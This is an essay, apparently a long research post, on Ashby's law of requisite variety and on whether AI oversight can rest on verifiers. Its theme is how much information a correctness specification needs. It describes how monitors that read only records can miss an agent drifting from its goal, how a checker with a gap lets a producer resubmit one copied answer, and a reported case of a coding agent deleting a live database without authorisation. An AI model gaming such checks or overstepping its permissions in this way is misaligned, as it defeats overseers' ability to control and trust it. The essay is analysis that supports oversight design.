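# Specifying What Counts as Correct: Requisite Variety and the Limits of Verification-Based Oversight

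## Ashby's law, verifiers, and what a verifier has to be told

The law of requisite variety is a theorem about regulation, which means keeping some quantity within acceptable limits despite outside disturbances. Roughly, a regulator that faces many different disturbances needs many different responses, and if it has too few, some of the disturbance will reach whatever it protects. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out the law in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), with a proof that needs little more than counting. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. "Variety" is Ashby's word for the number of distinguishable states or options in a set, which he usually measured in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of that number.

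The law now turns up in arguments about artificial intelligence. If people are the regulator and a capable AI system is the source of the disturbances, the law seems to limit how much control people can have. Many people who work on AI oversight reply that an overseer need not match the AI move for move, because checking a piece of work is usually much easier than producing it. They conclude that a small verifier, meaning any procedure that accepts or rejects the work, can keep a much more capable producer in check. But a verifier tests work against some definition of "correct", and somebody has to provide that definition. Providing it may bring back the burden that checking removes.

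### The game and the law

Ashby begins with a game for two players, D and R, who can both see this table:

| | R plays α | R plays β | R plays γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **D plays 1** | b | a | c |
| **D plays 2** | a | c | b |
| **D plays 3** | c | b | a |

D picks a row. R sees the choice and picks a column, and the letter in the cell is the outcome. Suppose R wants an *a*. R picks β if D picks 1, α if D picks 2, and γ if D picks 3. This gets R an *a* every time, and R could always get a *b* or a *c* by picking different columns.

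If R loses γ, it can still produce *a* in rows 1 and 2, but in row 3 it can only get *b* or *c*, so at least two different outcomes will occur over a run of games. If R has only α, the outcomes are *b*, *a* and *c*, as varied as D's moves, so R no longer reduces the variety.

The general result applies to tables in which no column contains the same outcome twice. In such a table, R can get the same outcome from two rows only by choosing a different column for each, so one outcome can cover at most as many rows as there are columns. A table with *r* rows and *c* columns therefore leaves at least *r*/*c* different outcomes, however well R plays. Ashby's example has nine rows and three columns, so it leaves at least three. If variety is measured logarithmically, the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of D minus the variety of R.

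The game becomes a model of regulation when D is the set of disturbances and R is the regulator. The table, T, is the part of the world that the regulator cannot change. The outcomes, E, are the states of whatever matters, and Ashby writes η (eta) for the set of acceptable outcomes. In one of his examples, a water-bath with a thermostat, D includes cold flasks and draughts, E is the temperature of the water, and η is the range from 36 to 37°C.

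The ban on repeated outcomes makes the game hard for R on purpose. Real surroundings often absorb some of the disturbance unaided. Ashby contrasts a tortoise with a fencer who wears no armour. The fencer has to watch each attack and meet it with its own parry, whereas the tortoise's shell turns a whole range of blows and bites into much the same negligible knock, and the tortoise need do nothing. In a second table of Ashby's, with five rows and four columns, R can play γ without looking and still get an *a* against four of D's five moves. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online reference page by the cyberneticists Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn, writes the law with a term for this effect:

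V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

Each V is a variety in bits, and K is the reduction that passive buffering achieves whatever the regulator does. For example, 64 possible disturbances have a variety of 6 bits. If the surroundings merge them in groups of four, K is 2 bits. A regulator with eight responses can remove at most 3 more bits, which leaves at least 1 bit, or two distinct outcomes. The regulator still succeeds if η contains all the outcomes that occur.

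People who cite the law often drop K and say that a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. Principia Cybernetica Web warns that this version does not hold in general. Its counterexample is a bacterium that can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment. The formula also gives only a lower bound, so even a large variety in R does not guarantee the wanted outcome. In Ashby's five-row table, for example, no cell contains a *c*, so a player who wants one loses whatever he does.

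Ashby insisted that the law does not depend on experiment, because it describes which arrangements of a table are possible. Building a cleverer machine therefore cannot refute it. When someone applies the law to AI, the doubtful steps are choosing what stands in for D and R and judging how much T absorbs.

### The case against human oversight, and the usual reply

Ashby concluded from the law that a regulator can do no more than its capacity as a channel of communication allows. One of his exercises asks whether a general can keep up with ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. The general's ten signallers can together pass him 576,000 bits a day, about a seventeenth of what he would need. Similar arguments have been made about AI. *The Queen's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, compares a person working beside a stronger AI to a chess player who may move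 only the queen, and only after rolling a six. It cites Ashby's law as suggesting "fundamental limits to human control over more capable systems". *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026), a proposal for how companies should govern AI agents, argues that the variety of the agents' behaviour grows combinatorially with their number, tools and autonomy while human variety stays fixed, so unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially". *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems* (Li and Lu, 2026) applies the same requirement to the gate, its term for the supervisory control on a system. The gate must be able to tell apart enough classes to cover the diversity of behaviour that the system actually shows.

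A reader of *The Queen's Dilemma* asked its author how much of the argument comes from Ashby's law, and guessed that the post treated a more capable system as one with more available moves. The argument needs some such step, but the step is less secure than it looks. In Li and Lu's formula, a system's behavioural variety is log₂(1 + *MS*), where *M* is the number of tasks in its scope and *S*, between 0 and 1, is the share of them that it can handle. For a scope of a thousand tasks, doubling *S* from a half to one raises the variety only from about nine bits to about ten. They conclude that the ceiling on the cost of supervision depends on scope, which is a product decision, and not on capability. That seems to me too strong a claim about oversight in general, because the formula counts tasks and ignores the many ways of doing each one, and a stronger system presumably finds more of those.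 Li and Lu concede that their conclusion no longer holds unconditionally if behavioural diversity scales in some other way.

Telukunta and colleagues' formal argument has a different weakness, because its first inequality holds for every overseer, however ineffective. The inequality is H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A | O), where H is variety weighted by how often each state occurs, A is the agents' behaviour and O is the oversight system. The right-hand side is the information that O and A share, which can never exceed the information in O. Their second inequality can fail. It requires human variety multiplied by an engineered gain to at least equal the agents' peak variety. The gain comes from automated triage, summaries and rules that pass only exceptions to a person. The paper's remedy is therefore to amplify the overseer. Ashby shared this hope, since he thought a designer could amplify regulation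 by building it in stages.

The usual reply is that the AI does have far more variety than the overseer, but this doesn't matter because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. In a sudoku, for example, a producer could hand in any of 9⁸¹ filled grids, which is about 257 bits of variety, and finding the right one may take a long search. But it takes only a few minutes to check that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9 and that the printed clues are still in place. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls this "easy verification", where checking is structurally easier than full understanding, and gives protein folding and new mathematical proofs as examples.

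The reply does not break Ashby's law, and his table makes clear why. The checker is a regulator with two responses:

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct grid** | a correct grid goes out | nothing goes out |
| **Faulty grid** | a faulty grid goes out | nothing goes out |

Every row in the right-hand column has the same harmless outcome, however many faulty grids there are. This is buffering, like the tortoise's shell, but on the largest possible scale, and it is why one bit of response can hold off 257 bits of disturbance. It works only if rejection is harmless. An automatic pilot cannot reject a gust of wind, and stopping an AI agent in the middle of a task may leave things worse.

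It also depends on the verifier being able to tell the two rows apart. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on AI in university mathematics, accepts that oversight takes less effort than production where a bounded check exists, but argues that the tasks for which AI is most useful have no such check. It lists ill-structured modelling, unfamiliar problems and research-level argument, and holds that verifying such work takes the full competence needed to do it. This is too broad for research-level argument, because once someone has written an argument in a language that a proof-checking program can read, the check is mechanical, however hard the argument was to find. The claim does hold for modelling a messy situation, where the difficulty is largely that nobody has written down what a right answer would be.

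### What the verifier needs before it can start

In chapter 12, under the heading "regulation by vetoer", Ashby describes about the simplest device that could do a verifier's job. A system T wanders from state to state and is coupled to a part R, whose input is either "bad" or "good". R can never settle while its input is "bad", and it stays where it is while its input is "good". Two coupled machines come to rest only when each is at rest in the conditions the other provides, so this pair can stop only when R's input is "good". The step that matters here is to connect T to R so that every state in η, the set of desirable states, gives R the input "good" and every other state gives it "bad". The pair can then come to rest only in η. An onlooker would see it hunt for a desirable state and stay there once it had found one.

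Ashby's everyday example of such two-valued feedback is the selector in a telephone exchange, which tries one line after another, gets back "engaged" or "disengaged", and stops at the first free line. A programming agent that rewrites its code until the tests pass works in much the same way.

R has no model of T and no information about how to reach a good state; it only keeps things moving until the input changes. Everything particular to the task lies in the connection from T to R, which sorts states into good and bad. This connection is the correctness predicate, the yes-or-no test that the verifier applies, and it defines "correct" in practice, whether or not anyone intended it to. A specification is the same predicate written down in a formal or natural language.

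One of Ashby's exercises, about finding a particular card in a shuffled pack, shows the difference between searching and checking. Going through the pack card by card takes 26.5 looks on average, while drawing a card, putting it back and reshuffling each time takes 52. The better search method roughly halves the work, but both methods use the same test ("is this the card?"), and neither can begin until someone has named the card.

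*Some Simple Economics of AGI* holds that people can safely automate a task if they can afford to verify the result, even when the cost of full specification goes to infinity. This appears to deny that anyone has to specify what counts as correct, but the disagreement is mostly over the word "specification", which the paper uses to mean codifying the task itself, as the programmers of older automation had to. A chemist can test a predicted protein structure against a measured one without knowing how the AI arrived at it, but still needs to know what would count as a match.

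Ashby openly says that his theory does not provide the sorting of outcomes into good and bad. Section 12/1 states that the essential variables and the acceptable set come "before all else", and that we cannot undertake regulation, or even discuss it, until we know what is important and what is wanted. These differ from case to case: a cat must keep itself dry and a fish must keep itself wet, and one room has to be hot because it is an incubator while another has to be cold because it is a refrigerator. Throughout the book, Ashby assumes that "outside considerations" have already settled the goal, and he addresses only how to reach it.

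A biologist can easily specify an organism's acceptable states because they are the ones in which it survives, and natural selection has built them in over a couple of billion years. Nothing comparable has settled which computer programs are safe or which business decisions are acceptable. Even in Ashby's own examples, the acceptable set becomes harder to specify when the regulator is a person doing a job. He writes that the acceptable set for a railway signalman handling several trains at once will certainly include "no collision" and "will probably include others as well". Ashby did not need to list the others for his purposes, but someone who wanted a machine to check the signalman's work would have to.

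In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They list goal-setting as a separate requirement from requisite variety, a working control loop, and sufficient alignment between the goals of a system's parts. They add that goals may be vague, that their holders may never have put them into words, and that an entity in control must be able to change them. On this account, an overseer could fully satisfy Ashby's law and still not be in control because no one had set a goal.

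Ashby's diagrams include a controller, C, who sets the goal and whom R must obey. If R regulates perfectly, C has complete control and gets whatever outcome it names, whatever D does. In another exercise, C wants to send 20 bits a second through to the outcome, while D would make the outcome vary by 2 bits a second if R did not act. C can reach the outcome only through R, so the channel from C to R must carry at least 20 bits a second, however well R cancels the disturbance. An overseer who writes one fixed specification has an easier task than C, who keeps changing the target, but the overseer must still communicate the goal to the regulator.

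Law shows what it takes in practice to turn a requirement into something a verifier can check. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) applies Ashby's law to audits of AI agents, but calls this "an application, not an information-theoretic proof". Its narrower, more useful point is that nobody can regulate a legal condition until someone has made it measurable, found a way to sense it, connected it to a decision rule and tied that rule to an intervention. The European Union's AI Act requires human overseers who can interpret a system's behaviour, intervene and override it, but as written, this requirement doesn't specify anything a verifier could compute.

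Engineers distinguish verification, which compares the work with the specification, from validation, which compares the specification with what people meant by it. Ashby's vetoer only verifies. Suppose someone writes a sudoku checker that tests the rows, columns and boxes but not the printed clues. It will accept any valid grid as the answer to any puzzle, so a producer can copy one solved grid and submit it every time. Testing the checker against its own specification would reveal no fault. Only someone who knows what a sudoku is supposed to be can see that the specification omits the clues.

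Once the clues are included, a sudoku can be fully specified in two sentences, although the number of possible puzzles is enormous. So the size of the acceptable set does not determine how long its description must be. Ashby measured design as selection, the number of bits needed to narrow the possible machines to the one wanted, and this measure would apply to predicates as well. Nobody has a two-sentence specification of "this program is safe to run" or "this plan is good for the patient". We would need to know how much variety such a predicate must contain and who must supply it.

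## The view that the variety returns in the specification

Someone who trusts verification can object that the law of requisite variety does not address how the acceptable set η is defined. Ashby takes η as given, and the law's inequality has no term for it. So the law does not imply that η is hard to specify, and anyone worried about the difficulty of specification needs another argument.

This reading of the law is right. But Ashby himself gives the other argument two chapters later, when he asks what it takes to make a regulator. Somebody has to make a verifier too, and much of the work is specifying what it should accept.

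### Design as a message

Ashby looks for what every case of one thing designing another has in common, from a mechanic making a bicycle to genes determining the form of a heart. In each case, many results were possible at the start and something narrowed them down to one. He therefore treats design as a message from the maker to the thing made. To keep track of the quantities, he suggests imagining that the designer must do all the work over the telephone. If there are *N* possible machines and the designer wants exactly one of them, log₂ *N* bits must be sent, which he calls the quantity of selection.

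This measure does not depend on how someone makes the choice. An engineer who hesitates between three radio circuits and then picks one supplies 1.6 bits, and so does an owner who sets a three-way switch on the finished radio.

Selection can proceed in stages, with each stage supplying some of the bits required. Picking one card from a pack of 52 takes log₂ 52, or about 5.7 bits. Naming the suit supplies 2 bits and leaves 13 cards. Another 3 bits reduce those 13 to between one and two cards on average, and a unique card cannot be identified without the remaining 0.7 bits. Ashby calls this limit absolute for any machine and any method of selection. The bits may come from different sources. A husband can rule out every car over £1,000 and leave the rest of the choice to his wife, who may decide by tossing a coin. Such supplementation changes who supplies the bits but not how many are needed.

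One of his exercises is to work out how much design goes into a penny stamp. Specifying the stamp as a pattern of 15,000 dots, each at one of ten intensities, takes 15,000 × log₂ 10 bits, or nearly 50,000. Specifying it as the Queen's choice from three submitted designs takes log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.6. Both answers are right because the measure applies to a choice from a particular set, not to the stamp alone. The Queen needed only 1.6 bits because an artist had already supplied nearly all the rest.

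### What the vetoer has to be told

A correctness predicate is a machine in this sense. Its input is the producer's output, and its response is "good" or "bad". Suppose there are 1,024 possible outputs. A predicate gives one of two answers for each, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible predicates, and specifying an arbitrary one takes 1,024 bits, one for each possible output. The verifier still returns only one bit each time it runs.

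| Possible outputs | Bits to name one output | Bits in one verdict | Bits to fix an arbitrary predicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10 | 1 | 1,024 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 1 | 1,048,576 |
| 9⁸¹ (filled sudoku grids) | 257 | 1 | 9⁸¹, about 2 × 10⁷⁷ |

People who say checking is easy are usually comparing the second and third columns. The fourth column shows the work of setting up the check, which doubles with each bit added to the producer's output. Nobody could write out an arbitrary predicate over sudoku grids, but the actual rules of sudoku fit in two sentences because they are far from arbitrary. The opposing view starts from that fact.

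The variety returns because the verifier, although it needs only one bit of response, must still sort the outputs, and there are many possible ways to sort them. An overseer who rules on 1,000 outputs supplies 1,000 of the 1,024 bits. That leaves 2²⁴ predicates, nearly 17 million, that fit the instructions but disagree about the other 24 outputs. Some rule will still settle those cases, perhaps a programmer's decision to accept whatever the overseer has not forbidden. That rule supplies the missing 24 bits, although nobody considered those outputs.

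The specification takes fewer bits if good outputs are rare and the overseer knows how many there are. If exactly one of the 1,024 is good, identifying it takes 10 bits. If exactly ten are, identifying them takes about 78. The overseer also needs to specify only the differences that matter. In another of Ashby's exercises, a designer connects three resistors in parallel, each of 10, 20 or 30 ohms. Distinguishing the 27 possible choices takes 4.8 bits, but they produce only ten different overall resistances, so specifying the electrical behaviour takes 3.3 bits. Such reductions help with small cases but do not solve the main problem, which is that the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with their length.

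Recent papers on AI alignment reach similar results by other routes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a lower bound on how much information a safe reward function, which scores outcomes for an AI system to pursue, must carry about the true one, and concludes that the amount is prohibitive under its conditions. One condition is that the true scores of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution. These scores are like the arbitrary predicate, with numbers in place of verdicts, because the score of one outcome gives no hint about the next. The theorem therefore shows at least how much information would be needed if human preferences had no pattern, but it is not evidence that they have none.

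*The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) treats human feedback as a channel between designer and machine. People compress their values into judgements, then express those judgements as ratings or other signals, and each stage has a limited capacity. The paper derives a floor under the remaining error that does not depend on the size of the dataset, so more ratings of the same kind do not lower it. It concludes that reaching a target error takes capacity that grows with the complexity of the values. This is persuasive if there is a limit on what people can put into their judgements at all. If the channel were only slow, it could carry any number of bits given enough time. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) measures how much communication alignment takes. It proves that no method can guarantee alignment efficiently over too many tasks or agents at once, and recommends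 choosing fewer tasks.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an overseer cannot always save the bits by having a monitor work out the goal from the AI system's own records. Suppose two runs of a system leave exactly the same record, but in one of them the system has drifted from its authorised goal. A monitor that reads only the record must give the same answer for both runs, so one answer is wrong. Adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't help. Li, Liu and colleagues give the example of an invented reference in a bibliography. It can look just like a real one, with authors, journal and year, and only a search of the literature will tell them apart. They observe that formal verification has the same gap, because it takes its specification as given.

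### Good at every step and good overall

Overseers of AI agents often approve actions one at a time, which seems to avoid the difficulty. Judging one action is easier than defining a good week's work, and the same small predicate can be reused. Ashby explains why repetition helps. Suppose a water-bath is disturbed 400 times in a year, each time by a draught, sunshine or a cold flask. There are 3⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences of disturbances, but a device with three fixed responses can deal with all of them.

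But he also warns that "good" for the whole run does not follow from "good" for each part and "must be defined anew". A man who buys three lottery tickets and wins with one has done well overall, but a man who stands trial three times for murder and is acquitted once has not, though each had one good result and two bad ones. Three steps have eight possible sequences of good and bad results, so there are 256 ways to define which sequences are good overall. The lottery and the trials follow two of these definitions, which agree when all three results are the same and disagree about the six mixed sequences. Ten steps have 1,024 sequences, so specifying an arbitrary definition of "good overall" would again take 1,024 bits.

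A veto at each step changes this somewhat. If the overseer blocks every bad action, only runs made up entirely of good actions can happen, and both the lottery rule and the trial rule count such runs as good. So these two examples alone are not enough to reject step-by-step approval. It is the right method when any single bad step ruins everything, as when each disturbance threatens an organism with death. Li and colleagues mention such a case in AI, where a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database without authorisation during a freeze on changes. An overseer who had to approve that command could have stopped it.

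Approving steps one at a time can block an acceptable whole. Deleting the only copy of a file looks bad, but deleting it after making a backup looks fine, so the verdict depends on the earlier steps. More seriously, every step can be acceptable while the whole is not. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* describes two agents in one company. Agent A may read a deal room that holds confidential information about a transaction, and Agent B may send messages to the trading desk. Each action is within the rules, and the company breaks the law only if something A read ended up in something B sent. A policy that looks at one actor, one resource and one action at a time would approve both actions whether or not this happened. Because the verdicts are the same in both cases, none of the 1,024-bit definitions over sequences of verdicts would help either. The overseer would have to judge whether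 information passed from A to B, which the individual verdicts leave out.

The same difficulty affects an otherwise useful calculation of how often to check an agent. Li and colleagues assume that each unit of work is correct with probability at least *p*, given that the earlier ones were. All *L* units in a stretch are then correct with probability at least *p*ᴸ. If *p* is 0.95, an overseer who wants at least an even chance of a correct stretch must check every 13 units, because 0.95¹³ is about 0.51 and 0.95¹⁴ is about 0.49. They specify that the test for a correct unit must cover irreversible consequences, but the calculation applies to the success of the whole task only if correct units are enough for success. In the case of the two agents they are not, so checking more often would not help.

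A richer record would help. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* gives a general criterion: a record can establish a legal finding about particular events only if it contains a typing, which assigns the recorded events to legal categories, and the relation on which the finding depends, such as where a piece of information came from or whether an authority was still valid. An ordinary log may show that an agent sent a message at 14:05 and had permission to send it. Whether protected data left the company depends on what sort of data the message contained and whether the channel led outside. Whether a person could have intervened depends on who had the authority at that moment and how much time they had to use it. Making the log tamper-proof answers neither question, because it shows only that nobody altered the entries.

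Making a legal condition measurable means marking which documents are confidential, which channels are external and which messages derive from which sources. Each mark is a small selection, and more are needed as new documents and channels appear. The rule "confidential information must not reach traders" is only a few words long, but a machine needs many more bits to apply it, most of which do not look like part of the specification.

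So far, only an argument supports the criterion. Janssen, its author, constructs four kinds of finding and shows that a bare log is not enough to settle any of them. He has designed an experiment in which one panel of experts would see only logs, a second would also see the origins of information, and a third would see the logs, the origins and the legal categories, but he reports no results. He says the criterion would be false or trivial if the first panel did as well as the third on findings that depend on relations. He also accepts that even the richest record would miss information that a person carries from one screen to another, or that an agent summarises in a way that loses its source.

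### Matching the variety of moral judgement

Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, apply Ashby's law to the definition of "good". They want society to write an explicit utility function for AI systems that scores how ethically desirable each event is. They imagine an attacker who knows what people find ethical and searches for cases that the function scores wrongly. If people's judgements depend on a feature for which the function has no parameter, such as an emotional one, the attacker can build a case in which that feature determines the judgement. Since the function cannot change how varied human morality is, they argue, the only defence is to increase the function's variety.

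To find out which features matter, Aliman and Kester turn to psychology, particularly Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray's theory of dyadic morality. According to this theory, people condemn an act to the extent that they see an intentional agent harming a vulnerable victim. What they see varies with culture and experience and changes over time. A function that scores only results, such as classical utilitarianism's U(s′), where s′ is the state of affairs after an action, therefore seems too simple. Aliman and Kester replace it with U*ₓ*(s, a, s′), where s is the state before, a is the action, and *x* is the person judging. For example, a patient's death from illness and a patient's poisoning by a nurse may result in nearly the same state of affairs, but U*ₓ* can score them differently.

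The extra arguments add many values to specify. With ten possible states and four actions, U(s′) has ten values to fix, and U(s, a, s′) has 10 × 4 × 10, or 400. Separate functions for a thousand people would have 400,000. If the law did require this, the variety would have returned in the specification.

However, the law only suggests this. To apply the law, let D be the attacker's cases, R the function's verdicts, and the outcome whether a verdict agrees with most people's. If the verdicts are "ethical" and "unethical", R has two responses. The outcome "agrees" occurs repeatedly in each column of the table, because "ethical" is the right answer to endless cases. That repetition makes the buffering term K enormous, so two responses can satisfy the law however rich human morality is, just as they do for sudoku.

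The support for the move to U*ₓ*(s, a, s′) comes from the simpler argument that Li and colleagues use about monitors. A function that depends only on the end state must give the same score to any two events that end alike, so if people judge them differently, it will be wrong about at least one. This argument applies if Schein and Gray are right about how people judge, and it does not depend on the law of requisite variety. However, one could also meet it by keeping U(s′) and including the history in the description of the state. A function with the extra parameters could also still weigh them badly. The argument shows that certain distinctions have to be available somewhere, but not how many bits it takes to use them correctly. That is a question for Ashby's measure of selection, and Aliman and Kester do not calculate an answer.

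They also rely on Roger Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. They infer that an ethical utility function must be a model of human ethical intuitions. But as *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* points out, the theorem concerns regulators that sense, decide and affect what happens next, so it does not cover a device that only evaluates. Even where the theorem applies, it does not supply the content of the model.

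Aliman and Kester's practical design gives up much of the variety they ask for. They admit that having people score possible future events one by one, perhaps by watching films of them, would not scale. Instead, society would agree on a common set of measurable factors, each person would choose weights and a few simple curves for those factors, and the results would be added up. A person who weights twenty clusters of factors supplies twenty weights and twenty curves, no matter how many events may later need scoring. This is a reasonable approximation, but it assumes that moral judgement has a simple structure. They have not tested any of it experimentally in the paper.

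They also propose reducing the variety that the function has to match. If AI systems promoted everyone's well-being, people's experiences and surroundings might become more alike, and their moral judgements might converge. Reducing D in this way is consistent with Ashby's law. But the attacker argument relied on the assumption that the function could not influence human morality, and an overseer has some reason to worry about a regulator that succeeds by changing the standards people judge it by.

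### The complexity of value

The best argument that definitions of "good" are long comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on the safety of future AI at the Singularity Institute. In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), he wrote that people new to the problem of making a superintelligent AI turn out well often propose a simple design that is supposed to be enough. He thought the problem could be solved, but that the solution would not be simple.

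Yudkowsky's measure of length differs from Ashby's. A count of predicates treats a simple predicate and a complicated one alike, whereas *Complexity of value* uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a thing. Yudkowsky claims that the set of good futures has no brief description. More exactly, an AI's preferences would need to contain a large amount of information for it to do acceptably right things without looking at humans any further. Pointing out that some huge sets, such as the valid sudoku grids, have brief descriptions is therefore not enough to answer him.

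Yudkowsky illustrates this with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, among them life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. These do not seem to reduce to one another. An agent that cared only about happiness might sometimes promote freedom, since a little more freedom may make a person happier, but a powerful agent of that kind would have better ways to maximise happiness, such as setting a great many brains permanently to bliss. He imagines someone trying to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI that keeps suggesting things of this sort. When the person rules out a wire in the brain's pleasure centre, the AI offers a life in a simulation. When the person says that relationships must be real, the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Each answer adds information that the earlier ones did not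 imply.

He contrasts this with learning about the world, which has a simple core, roughly to prefer simple hypotheses that fit the evidence. That is why a species that evolved to find fruit and avoid snakes could discover general relativity. If values have no such core, good behaviour on a varied set of moral problems gives little assurance about a different one. For a verifier, this would mean that the overseer could not give a few examples and rely on the machine to fill in the remaining bits.

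His argument that nobody will find a clever short formula is weaker. He points out that most strings of 1,000 bytes are not compressible, and says that fewer than 1 in 1,024 can shrink to 990 bytes. The true share is below one in 10²³, because 1 in 1,024 is roughly the figure for saving ten bits, not ten bytes. But this applies to strings picked at random, whereas evolution and culture produced human values, and both could have left regularities. Frankena's list is better evidence, though it shows only that there are several values, and several things can still have a fairly short description.

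His earlier essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) contains a thought experiment that also fits Ashby's vetoer. An "Outcome Pump" is a small time machine that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. It has no mind, and it selects only for the outcome, not for how the outcome comes about. A man in a wheelchair, whose mother is trapped in a burning building, uses it to favour futures in which she is far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he forbids explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. As he adds exceptions, the wish grows towards a table that records his judgement of every possible course of events. Such a table is the arbitrary predicate, with its one bit per output. The essay concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

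The story shows why the range of possible outputs matters so much. A human rescuer would never think of blowing up the building, so the man's request to a rescuer could be short. The pump can reach any outcome that physics allows, and every outcome it can reach is another case for his definition to get right. On this view, a more capable producer makes the same specification less adequate, even if nobody has changed a word of it. (What omissions cost in practice is a separate matter.)

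*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* now opens with a note that Yudkowsky added in May 2024, after people had read it as a prediction that machines would be unable to understand human values. He denies that he meant this. His point is about how much information it takes to make an AI want the right things, and a machine might predict people's judgements perfectly without acting on them. This distinction matters because present-day language models contain a great deal of information about what people approve of. In Ashby's terms, it is the difference between having an item in the set and selecting it. But the penny stamp example shows that selecting can take little information once someone else has prepared the candidates. If a model already contained a good representation of human values, pointing to it might take few bits. The main difficulty would then be making sure that the overseer had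 pointed to the right thing.

The thesis also applies only if the AI cannot observe humans any further. It specifies how much information the AI needs in total, but leaves open when and how that information arrives. In 2011, Yudkowsky recommended that AI learn human values in detail and inherit them, rather than that someone write them out. His examples also concern agents free to shape the whole future. An overseer checking whether a program sorts a list correctly doesn't need Frankena's list of intrinsic values.

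## The view that a short specification can be enough

A specification for sorting a list needs only two conditions. The output must be in order, and it must contain exactly the items that went in. Once an overseer has written these down, a machine can use them to check every list a program sorts. People who think the burden of specification is manageable usually have cases like this in mind, where the overseer does a small, fixed amount of work and the machine applies the result repeatedly. Ashby explained how such a gain is possible in the last two chapters of his book.

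### Amplification

Ashby begins with the difficulty that making a regulator, rather than a useless machine, is itself an act of regulation, so it seems that nobody could get a regulator without already having one. He answers that for living things the regress ends in natural selection. The maker's capacity also doesn't limit the capacity of what it makes, so a small regulator can make a larger one.

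Ashby's example is a water-bath whose temperature needs correcting 100 times a day for a year. Each correction is a one-bit choice between raising and lowering the temperature, so someone doing the job by hand would have to supply 36,500 bits. Suppose that person could instead make a thermostat using 1,000 bits, a figure Ashby picks for illustration. The thermostat then makes all 36,500 choices correctly, about 36 times the number of bits used to make it. It makes its first 1,000 choices in ten days, which matches the bits used to make it, and the ratio keeps growing for as long as the bath is in use.

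A short specification is consistent with the law of requisite variety, just as a crane is consistent with the conservation of energy. The crane's lifting power comes from coal or oil, not from the driver's push on the lever. Similarly, a thermostat gets its information from the bath it controls, so the designer never has to handle that information. Ashby also imagines twenty men who cannot keep 2,000 rooms comfortable by working the controls themselves, but can do it by maintaining air-conditioners. An overseer who writes a specification for an automatic verifier is like those mechanics, supplying only the way of sorting the information that each output brings to the check.

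The gain depends on the disturbances being alike, so that a draught in March needs the same response as a draught in November. Ashby treats repetition as one kind of constraint, meaning a regularity that makes the real variety smaller than it first appears. If nobody can enlarge the regulator or relax the goal, he writes, the only way left to succeed is to find a constraint. His example of a job without repetition is an observatory director preparing for a supernova. The director has to think about plates, filters and parts of the sky for an event that he will probably see once at most, so the planning is never reused.

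Ashby also relies on reducibility, meaning that a system divides into parts that do not affect one another. He describes a machine with 50 inputs, each with 25 possible settings, which makes about 10⁷⁰ combinations, too many to try. But if each input governs its own part of the machine, the right settings can be found one part at a time, in at most 50 × 25, or 1,250, trials. He thought most of the world was reducible and that people take this for granted. In an irreducible world, turning a page of his book might change the lights and start the table moving.

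Reducibility shortens specifications as well as searches. Each of the 1,024 possible outputs in the earlier example can be written as a string of ten binary digits. An arbitrary predicate over them takes 1,024 bits to specify. But if an output is good exactly when its first five digits and its last five digits are each good, the predicate takes only 64 bits, because each half has 32 possible values and needs 32 bits. If the verdict on one half depends on the other, the overseer may need all 1,024 bits again. The two agents in the deal room were an example of such dependence, since A's reading and B's message were each harmless and only the connection between them broke the law.

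A thermostat also stops being worthwhile if people keep changing what they want from it. An owner who needed a new design every week would have to supply 1,000 bits to avoid supplying 700.

### What a short rule takes for granted

Suppose an overseer wants to accept exactly the ten-bit strings that contain at most three 1s. There are 176 of them (1 + 10 + 45 + 120). Specifying an arbitrary set of 176 outputs from the 1,024 possible would take about 673 bits. But if the overseer and the verifier's builder have already agreed that the rule will have the form "at most k 1s", the overseer only has to send the threshold k. It must be one of the eleven numbers from 0 to 10, so sending it takes log₂ 11 bits, or about 3.5.

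A short specification of this kind works only if both sides already understand "count the 1s". If the verifier cannot count, the overseer would have to send a table of the number of 1s in each string. With 1,024 entries and eleven possible values for each, the table takes about 3,540 bits, more than three times as many as writing out a single predicate. Each further threshold then takes only 3.5 bits, so by the fourth rule the overseer has sent fewer bits in total than if it had written out every predicate.

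A specification is therefore short relative to a language that the overseer and the verifier share, and somebody had to build that language. A richer language adds little to the specification's length. If the language contained 1,000 properties like "number of 1s", choosing one of them would add about 10 bits, for a total of 13.5.

However, a short message can specify only a few predicates. The enlarged language has 1,000 properties and eleven thresholds, which makes at most 11,000 rules, out of 2¹⁰²⁴ possible predicates. Every language has a similar limit, because there are only 2²⁰ messages of 20 bits and each can name at most one predicate. The case for short specifications therefore depends on the predicates overseers want being among the few that someone's language can express briefly. This is clearly true for sorting. Yudkowsky's argument about human values amounts to the claim that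 it is false for "a good future". The two judgments are compatible, and most disagreements about oversight concern tasks somewhere in between.

### Short statements and long proofs

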